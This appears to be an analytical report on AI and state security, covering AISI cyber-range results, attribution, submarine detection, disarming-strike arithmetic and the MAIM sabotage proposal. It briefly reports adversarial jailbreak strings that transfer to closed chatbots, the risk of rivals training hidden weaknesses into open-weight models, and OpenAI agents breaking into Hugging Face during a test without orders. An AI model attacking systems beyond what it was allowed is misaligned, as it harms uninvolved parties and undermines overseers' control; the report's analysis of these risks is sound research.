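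If an attacker has hidden devices inside hardware that the target can't replace in time, it can reveal them during a crisis and still use them. A general reputation for skill may also discourage rivals from starting a serious conflict. The United States probably gained such a reputation when Stuxnet was exposed and Edward Snowden leaked details of its electronic spying, though it had wanted to keep both secret.

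Gartzke and Lindsay wrote about weapons that teams of experts built by hand. A frontier model that can find flaws by itself weakens their argument. The target can patch the flaw that the state has revealed, but the model may find another one next week. In Green and Long's terms, the state has other ways to achieve the same effect, so it can tolerate losing one. It would then be demonstrating that it can keep finding flaws, and until 2026 it was unclear whether models could do that against a well-protected network.

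### The tests of 2026

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

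AISI therefore built a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates that of a company doing sensitive research. It has separate systems for offices, management and laboratories, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches for intruders. AISI had planted a way in on its earlier networks, but not on this one. Models had to take control of the Windows computers in the research division. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

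According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could make a thousand attempts for $168,000, far less than Stuxnet cost. The models also developed new techniques and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

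Real attacks should be harder than AISI's test in several ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to alarms. One of the Windows features that protect passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the simulated network, Zero Energy, may be more secure than many live business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

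Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 give some evidence of how far rivals have copied these skills. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model in July. One test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and scored how far a model got in turning each into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives Kimi K3's score as 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the leading American models' average at about 76%. On average, those leading models ran code of their choice, the most valuable result for an attacker, on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

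The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible because a distilled model is only a partial copy, but a shortage of computing power could have had the same effect. Either way, the hardest cyber skills seem to spread more slowly than average ones, so a state could keep a lead in them longer than the usual estimate of four to seven months.

### Showing skill without giving away the method

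Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose that a state deliberately give up one of its secrets by privately telling a rival's leaders about a flaw in their systems that they had not found. The same message would contain the state's demands. The rival can fix that flaw, but it has good reason to think the state knows of others at least as bad. By giving up something that took time and money to find, the state also shows that it cares about the dispute. Because the message is private, the rival can give way without public embarrassment.

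Such a message is weaker evidence of a state's resolve when AI makes software flaws easy to find. A state that knows of two serious flaws loses a lot by giving one up, but a state whose model finds a new one every night loses almost nothing. Its message is then good evidence of its skill but not of its resolve. Neuman and Poznansky also warn that giving up one flaw may expose others that depend on the same way in. The rival could also misread the message. The two authors accept that some stakes are too high for this kind of pressure. For example, Taiwan is unlikely to give up its sovereignty under threat of a train derailment.

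States can also reveal an effect while hiding how they achieve it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real and, according to one of the people behind the plan, fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter them. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recommends the same approach for missiles. A navy could prove that it can hit ships from a great distance without disclosing how its missiles find them. He also points out that secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because crews who can't practise with it under realistic conditions will use it badly. AI models can at least practise on simulated networks that rivals can't observe.

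Public testing by a body like AISI is a newer way to demonstrate a capability without revealing the flaws it would exploit. Anyone who reads the Zero Energy results learns that OpenAI's models can break into a hardened network, but not which flaws they would find in the Russian railways. AISI had no part in building the models, so its findings should be more credible than OpenAI's own. But AISI is part of the British government, so a rival might suspect it of overstating what an ally's technology can do, and the rival would have to trust a test it couldn't repeat.

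Computing power is easier to demonstrate than software. According to an article in War on the Rocks, data centres and their power supplies are visible, and some hardware could use cryptography to prove how its owner had used it without disclosing the training method. This would show a rival how much AI a state can run, but not how good that AI is.

Rivals learn from even a careful demonstration that something is possible, and OpenAI's experience with o1 suggests that they may need only a few months to work out how to do it. When a state has several rivals, a private message to one does not deter the others, while a public announcement deters them all but also prompts them all to look for the method.

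### Copies that survive an attack

Copying its own models helps a state that fears losing them in a surprise attack. A nuclear force is expensive to duplicate, but the weights of a frontier model probably fit on a small stack of drives that the state can keep in a bunker, on a ship or in an embassy. Suppose a state stores 20 copies and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker destroys them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and on average two copies survive. With 100 copies, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 38,000.

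The assumption that the copies fail independently is a strong one. If an enemy has tampered with the file the state copied, all 20 copies fail together, however far apart they are. A state can reduce that risk by keeping some older versions offline.

The bigger weakness is hardware, because copies of the model can't run without it. If the state can run the model in only three data centres, and the attacker again has a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of losing all three is 73%, whether the state has 20 copies or 2,000. A state can disperse chips as well, but each additional site needs power, cooling and staff, and small sites can't run many copies at once. Survival is also only one of the hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a nuclear force. A surviving model also needs a connection to the people who give orders and to the networks it's meant to attack or defend. At RAND in the early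 1960s, the engineer Paul Baran worked on this problem by designing communication networks that would still function after an attack had destroyed many of their links.

Extra copies also give thieves more chances. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18% with 20 copies and 63% with 100. Encryption helps, but then the keys have to survive the attack as well.

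### Rivals that have the same model

A rival with a copy of a state's model can search it for weaknesses at leisure. Suppose an army uses the model to spot vehicles in drone video. The rival can test thousands of camouflage patterns on its copy until it finds one that hides a vehicle from the model, and the army will learn of the problem only on the battlefield. A rival can sometimes find weaknesses even without an exact copy. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of near-gibberish that made chatbots answer requests they should have refused. Many of these strings also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights the researchers had never seen, though they rarely worked on Claude 2.

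A state that builds on a rival's open-weight model takes a greater risk, since the rival may have deliberately trained a hidden weakness into it. To reduce that risk, the state could retrain the model on secret data, use several unrelated models and have people check what matters most. All of these take time or money, and retraining may not remove all of the original weaknesses.

Shared models might also make some wars less likely. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that states often fight because they disagree about who would win, and that nuclear weapons made peace more stable partly because each side could see roughly what the other had. Two states that run the same model know a good deal about each other's software, though not about the chips, data and staff behind it.

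### Who did it?

A state can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify, and every new holder of a capable model is another suspect. Suppose there are *n* suspects, all equally likely at first, and investigators find evidence that is nine times as likely if one particular suspect was responsible as if any other was. The probability that this suspect is the attacker is then 9/(*n* + 8), which is 90% with two suspects, 50% with ten and about 32% with twenty. To be 90% sure with ten suspects, investigators would need evidence nine times as strong.

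AI may also weaken the evidence used to identify attackers. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as the hours they work, the language of their code comments and the tools they reuse. Two governments that let the same model write their attack code may leave similar traces. Hackers can also fake these traces without AI. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics carried signs pointing to North Korea, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

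An AI can also attack without orders from any government, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a government traced such an attack to an American company and retaliated against the United States, it would be punishing a state that had not decided to attack.

Identifying the attacker is less of a problem when it wants a concession, because it has to tell the victim what it wants. The demand narrows the list of suspects and shows the victim what the attacker values. The victim can then threaten those interests even if it can't prove who carried out the attack. In an open war, there is usually little doubt about who is attacking. Uncertainty matters most for quiet peacetime attacks that are meant only to weaken a rival or steal from it.

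### Does a head start help defenders?

If the best models stay closed for a while, their developers can let defenders use them first. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as preparation time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, to security professionals. Elbaum adds that an American executive order allows the federal government to get access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before their public release.

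How much this helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. The table shows how many flaws are still open when attackers get an equally good model, assuming an organisation fixes a constant proportion of its remaining flaws each month.

| Time the organisation takes to fix half its remaining flaws | Still open after 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 6% | 1% |
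| 3 months | 79% | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 94% | 79% | 67% |

A large technology company might be in the top row, while a hospital or a water utility with old machines is probably closer to the bottom. A 30-day window therefore helps almost nobody much, but seven months is a real advantage for organisations that can use it. Even against an organisation in the top row, an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws. Defenders also have to start again when a better model finds flaws that its predecessor missed.

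Those who favour early access reply that defenders also have advantages. Defenders can inspect their own source code, which outsiders often can't, and one repair by a major supplier protects millions of customers once they install it. This argument seems right for widely used software with a wealthy owner. It is weaker for systems that nobody maintains, and attackers can exploit a published repair before users install it, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

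A government that gets a new model months before its rival can give it both to the people who protect its power stations and to those who plan attacks on foreign ones. The rival has no access during those months, so its networks are at their most exposed. Even if Washington sees early access as a head start for defence, Beijing may see it as a temporary advantage in attack, which would give Beijing a reason to steal the model or speed up its own.

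### Which threats survive copying?

Using software to retaliate in kind is the least reliable option. The target may patch the weakness before the state can exploit it, and a rival with the same model may find and fix it without any warning. According to another War on the Rocks article, cyber attacks also usually do less physical damage than conventional ones, so victims can bear them more easily. A reputation for finding new flaws still has some value, especially while the hardest skills remain difficult to copy, but a government would be unwise to rely on it for its security.

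A state can still deter by threatening sanctions, missiles or expulsions, which work just as well after a rival has copied its software. The United States has long said that it may answer a cyber attack with any instrument it chooses. Good Authority, a political science site, summarises Gartzke's argument that cyber attack is a weapon of the strong for this reason. On his account, the United States and Israel could risk attacking Iran's centrifuges partly because Iran had no attractive way of hitting back. The spread of AI has only a limited effect on this, since a weak state with a copied model still has to fear what a strong one could do to its ports and airfields.

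But no one would believe a threat to start a war over a stolen database. Threats of war limit how much damage an attacker will dare to do, but leave it free to do a great deal below that limit. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's nuclear weapons and those of Canada's allies did not prevent these attacks. Engadget reports that the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some of its online services down for days.

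Denial has to deal with the smaller attacks, and Zero Energy suggests that keeping every intruder out is becoming unrealistic. Resilience, which means limiting what an intruder can achieve and recovering quickly, looks more promising. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Utility workers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A rival gains little from knowing that a country can recover this way, so a state can advertise its resilience, much as it can a nuclear missile, and hope that attackers decide the effort is not worthwhile.

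Haigh's advice to British organisations after the Zero Energy result is mostly about resilience. He wants them to fix flaws within hours, isolate infected systems while keeping essential services running, and keep tested backups. He acknowledges that none of this is new. That is a reason for caution, because many organisations have failed to follow such advice for years. Resilience also takes trained staff and spare equipment, which a state can't copy from a rival.

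## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

Copying a nuclear missile's targeting software doesn't make the missile less destructive. A state with a weaker AI model is therefore still dangerous to invade if it has a few missiles that can reach the leading AI state's cities. If that stays true however far ahead the leader gets, nuclear weapons give weaker AI powers a minimum level of security, and no lead would give its holder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage over them.

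In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. He starts from Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and before 1945 a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to avoid conquest. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

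Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue rivals but not disarm them, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can also neutralise their nuclear forces. They suggest that AI might pinpoint mobile missile launchers, shield the leader against missiles, or make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. A leader might also try to stop a rival's orders from reaching its forces.

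### Finding submarines

To disarm a rival that has missile submarines, an attacker must locate all of them at once and track them until its weapons arrive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, though most carry fewer. The search covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the ocean distorts sound and is full of other noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

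AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that a country with a large AI lead could afford a dense network of radar satellites to look for wakes. It could add satellites with lidar, which uses pulses of light and, he says, can detect submarines up to 200 metres deep in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would detect a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Without the drones, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 27,000 square kilometres ten hours after a satellite detected it.

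Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the proposed technologies and found that only the use of AI to process recordings from passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would really improve submarine detection. He expects that improvement to be incremental. According to a summary of his work from MIT, quantum sensors and better acoustic sensors don't address what currently limits detection, while satellites and lidar would need implausibly large advances. Lidar is difficult because even very clear ocean water halves the strength of blue-green light roughly every 30 metres. After a pulse travels 200 metres down and 200 metres back, only about one part in 10,000 of its light is left, even if the submarine reflects all the light that reaches it.

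A submarine's owner can also respond by jamming sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard them, and Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and drones that threaten submarines can also protect them. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. American missile submarines can patrol elsewhere, however. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the nuclear powers could even put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

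An example from Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI makes the future look less secure. They imagine that by 2030 AI is speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the technology would have advanced by a century, to the level otherwise expected around 2130. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects the class to serve until late in the century. Before the last of the twelve submarines had gone on its first patrol, sensing technology would therefore be about fifty years past the level expected at the end of their service.

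Such an acceleration would upset forecasts that assume a normal pace of research. Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, but at ten times the usual speed, two decades of research would take two years. A faster pace wouldn't make seawater clearer, though, and someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the ocean. Faster research should therefore weaken Sanchez's physical objections less than his judgement about how distant the necessary advances are.

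Earlier predictions of a transparent ocean have a poor record. British Pugwash (2016) recounts that a scientist told a conference in the early 1970s that new technology had removed virtually all the technical barriers to finding submarines across whole oceans. However, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looks ahead to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that countering detection "may be insuperable".

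### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. An attacker has to find all of them deep inside enemy territory and hit them before they drive away. AI looks more promising for finding these trucks than for finding submarines. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and military parades have provided plenty of pictures of launchers to train a model on.

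The faster a missile arrives, the fewer warheads an attacker needs to destroy mobile launchers. Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, and an attacker's missile lands 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could then be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers across 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs at least 65 warheads for each launcher, or 13,000 for 200 launchers, which is more than three times the entire American stockpile. If the missile lands ten minutes after the sighting, the area shrinks to a ninth and the total to about 1,450 warheads. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

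The area also grows with the square of the launcher's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the number of warheads needed. Other countermeasures are just as simple. The defender can hang nets over roads or build decoy launchers, neither of which requires a frontier model, and in a crisis it could also attack the satellites. Radar works through cloud and darkness, and an attacker would need far fewer warheads if its missiles could receive new targeting information in flight. But it would then have to track every launcher continuously until impact.

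### Attacking command and control

An attacker may not have to destroy every missile if it can prevent the rival from ordering a launch. To do that, it would have to disable enough of the rival's warning and communication systems at once and keep them disabled. The United States has more than 150 such systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some nuclear command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI doesn't help much against these bunkers because they are hard to destroy even when their location is known.

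AI would probably help most with cyber attacks. Models have already broken into AISI's Zero Energy network, though nuclear networks are probably among the best protected in the world. An attacker would need to stay inside them undetected for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real network, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and encrypting messages with printed tables of random codes. He also points out that a cyber attack on communications disrupts them only temporarily, so the attacker must still destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovers.

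States have also arranged to retaliate without new orders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), supporters of such systems argue that they deter attacks on commanders, while critics argue that automation makes nuclear forces more dangerous. The paper's examples include VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The program relied partly on reports from spies whom Moscow had told to look for signs of an attack, so it may have fed Moscow's existing fears back to it.

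### Shooting down what is left

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia or China to the United States and travels through space at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. The defender has to detect the launch, tell warheads from decoys and hit each warhead with an interceptor. AI could speed up tracking and help design lighter interceptors. It might also learn to recognise decoys, but a rival can change its decoys or stage misleading tests for the defender's AI to learn from.

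Pimpale sees cost as the main obstacle to missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If interceptors cost only $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The United States could then keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It abandoned that idea after the Cold War, partly because of the expense, and is now reviving it in its Golden Dome programme.

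But Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two launch companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. Eliminating those costs would make their products two to three times cheaper, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is doubtful if the rival has a model only a few months behind.

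A rival can avoid a missile shield altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities, just as smugglers bring in drugs. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia. Hidden nuclear devices would be a frightening deterrent, though, because their discovery could start a war.

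### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a rival has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher. Firing a second warhead helps if the first malfunctions, but not if the target is a decoy.

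| Launchers | 90% reliability | 99% reliability | 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% chance of destroying all | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | practically zero | 13% | 82% |

Even a mediocre missile shield makes a first strike much more likely to succeed. If each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and the shield stops nine in ten of them, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 13% to 82%. If the rival fired first, about 20 of its 200 missiles would get through the same shield. A shield can therefore look like preparation for an attack, as Reagan's proposed shield did to Moscow.

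This calculation assumes that the launchers fail independently, but they all depend on the same commanders, codes and networks. AI may make this worse, because armed forces are integrating it ever more closely into nuclear command, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns. In the extreme case, an attack on the command system has a 99% chance of disabling all 200 launchers and a 1% chance of disabling none. The average number of surviving launchers is still two, but complete success is much more likely than if they failed independently. A reckless leader might accept the 1% risk of facing the whole arsenal.

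But the attacker can't count on such a common failure. If it has a 50% chance of disabling the command system, and otherwise has to rely on the 13% chance of destroying every launcher, its chance of success is only 57%. To reach 91%, it has to be 90% sure of disabling a secret system that it has never been able to test. Letters of last resort and separate communication channels could let some forces retaliate even if the main system failed. The attacker's own systems can also fail together. If a new kind of decoy fools the model that selects the targets, it will probably do so at every site.

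### Nobody can rehearse it

A central point in Fearon's argument is that no one could realistically test a disarming strike. An air traffic system is also extremely complicated, but engineers can watch it work every day and correct its faults. A disarming strike would happen once, with thousands of uncertain steps, against an enemy trying to make it fail. AI could produce simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were accurate. Some things would also remain unpredictable to any AI, such as a route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks that enough enemy deception may make it impossible for any computer to combine all the necessary sensor data.

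Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence can resemble Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game in which players make up the rules as they go, because someone can always imagine an AI clever enough to defeat any countermeasure. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but nuclear weapons would hardly be the main concern in that case.

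His argument shows only that the attacker would lack confidence, not that the attack would fail. It also assumes that the rival responds in time. Winter-Levy, who largely agrees with him, says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new advantages faster than the rival can adapt. A rival can see a new satellite network or missile shield being built and has years to react, but it may not notice that the leader's analysts have suddenly become much better at using data they already had. In that case, the time it takes to replace submarines is a serious problem, though nets and decoys could be ready much sooner.

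The country leading in AI might also decide that it doesn't need to be able to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon. Most academics think losing even a few cities would be so terrible that the exact number of surviving weapons hardly matters, but American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI greatly reduced retaliation without eliminating it, a threat to escalate might become more believable. Pimpale adds that precise missiles with small warheads could keep the death toll from a first strike in the tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. But the president would still have to risk American cities by relying on an AI system to have found all the enemy's weapons.

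### A false belief can be enough

Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the book, argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do and expect it to do. The book's editors add that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead a state to take preventive action. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear weapons could undermine mutual deterrence.

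Suppose two states in a crisis each fear that the other is about to strike. A state loses 100 if it is hit first, 60 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, and nothing if neither attacks. It does better to strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. If its leaders come to believe that AI has reduced the loss from striking first to 20, they will strike if they think the chance is above 20%. Their decision depends on that belief, whether or not the AI works. The enemy may also guess that the threshold has fallen and become more inclined to strike first itself.

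Fearon considers a planned attack out of the blue unlikely and worries more about this kind of mutual fear. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to shoot. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) already reported on a RAND study in which the main danger was AI encouraging people to take catastrophic risks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly trace the race itself to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

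States that fear for their nuclear weapons may protect them in ways that make accidents more likely, such as letting junior officers order a launch, driving mobile missiles faster, or preparing to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. So even if Fearon is right that deterrence will hold, the measures states take to maintain it could be dangerous. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars had already warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning 17 years later. Meanwhile, Russia and China have worked on weapons that are harder to find or intercept.

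### Large, small and absent arsenals

How much protection a state gets depends on the number of its weapons and where it keeps them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made these estimates of nuclear stockpiles for January 2025:

| State | Warheads | Main launch platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,300 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | about 3,700 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
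| China | about 600 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, some bombers |
| France | about 290 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | about 225 | Submarines |
| India | about 180 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | about 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | about 50 | Mostly mobile land-based missiles |

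To disarm Russia, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, truck-mounted missiles, silos and bombers within the same few minutes. China has fewer warheads but a similar variety of launchers. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker that could find and destroy that boat, along with the others in port, would disarm the country. A breakthrough in undersea sensing could therefore remove Britain's deterrent while leaving most of Russia's intact.

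North Korea is harder to judge. If it had ten launchers that could reach the United States, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have a 90% chance of destroying them all, and a modest missile shield might stop missiles from any that survived. Fearon nevertheless considers the country secure against invasion. He could argue that Seoul is within range of its conventional weapons, and that a president probably wouldn't accept a 10% chance of losing Los Angeles to remove Kim Jong Un. Range also matters. Pakistan's missiles can reach India but not the United States, so they provide a minimum level of deterrence only against India.

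Even a large nuclear arsenal protects only what its owner might plausibly start a nuclear war over. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and have still failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. But an AI leader could seize a disputed island or damage a nuclear rival's banks and ports, and the rival might not think either was worth a nuclear exchange. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as subnuclear dominance, and it seems much more attainable than a strategic monopoly.

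Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed AI leader, they would have to rely on their conventional forces and on an ally's promise to risk its own cities for theirs, whatever AI they develop or buy. Russia has no model near the frontier, but its nuclear arsenal gives it a minimum deterrent of its own, which these states lack.

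## Can states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage?

Russia could trust its nuclear arsenal today and still worry about what American AI will be able to do in five years. It might respond with a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, by bombing American data centres or quietly sabotaging them. If Washington expected that, it might decide that a bid for dominance was not worth starting.

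### Why a declining power may attack early

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states can usually find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they sometimes fail to reach one. A rising state may promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In 1914, for instance, German generals expected that by about 1917 Russia's new railways and larger army would make it too strong to defeat, and some wanted a war before then.

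Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how large the expected shift in power has to be. It must exceed what the two sides save by staying at peace.

Take two states that dispute something worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and for now each has an even chance of winning it. Each therefore expects 40 from a war, and peace saves 20. Next year the rising state will have an 85% chance of winning. It will then expect 75 from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves 25 for the declining state. The declining state does better to fight now for 40. What the rising state expects from a war has gone up by 35, more than the 20 that peace saves. If its chance of winning rose only to 65%, the shift would be 15, the declining state could still get up to 45 by waiting, and the two could settle. (The example ignores anything the rising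 state might concede this year, which would make peace a little easier.)

Whether Powell's condition is met depends on whether the gains from AI are gradual or abrupt, a distinction drawn by Pruet and colleagues. If AI improves the leader's chances by three points a year, the yearly shift never exceeds 20, so the weaker state can always wait another year and fight then on nearly the same terms. But the leader might suddenly become able to win without any losses. After such a jump, a war would be worth 100 to the leader, and the weaker state would be left with nothing. The expected shift is then 60 multiplied by the probability of the jump, so the weaker state should attack if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance of the jump happening before it can next act.

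A weaker state has less reason to attack the leader if it has a nuclear arsenal the leader can't destroy, because it would keep some power even after the leader jumped ahead. But a state loses less through sabotage than through war, so it might resort to sabotage over a smaller expected shift in power.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this incentive into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. MAIM is instead mostly deterrence by denial, because the sabotage would come before the rivals had suffered any harm.

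The main trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. Amodei's proposed speed limit covers much the same activity. Hendrycks has described the threshold as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt superintelligence development.

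States would watch one another's projects through espionage. If they saw a recursion coming, they would respond in steps, so that the target had a chance to back down at each one:

1. covert sabotage of the project;
2. open cyberattacks on it;
3. physical attacks on data centres;
4. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Several measures are meant to keep this stable. States would tell each other in advance what they would do and why, and keep discussing where the thresholds lie. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them heavily. Inspections would gradually replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare the early stages of MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for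 some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify, but don't expect it to last for decades as nuclear deterrence has.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a government that favours MAIM might choose not to aim for the highest level of security, so that rivals could still see what its developers were doing. But weak security also lets rivals steal the model, and criminals might get it too.

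### Unclear thresholds

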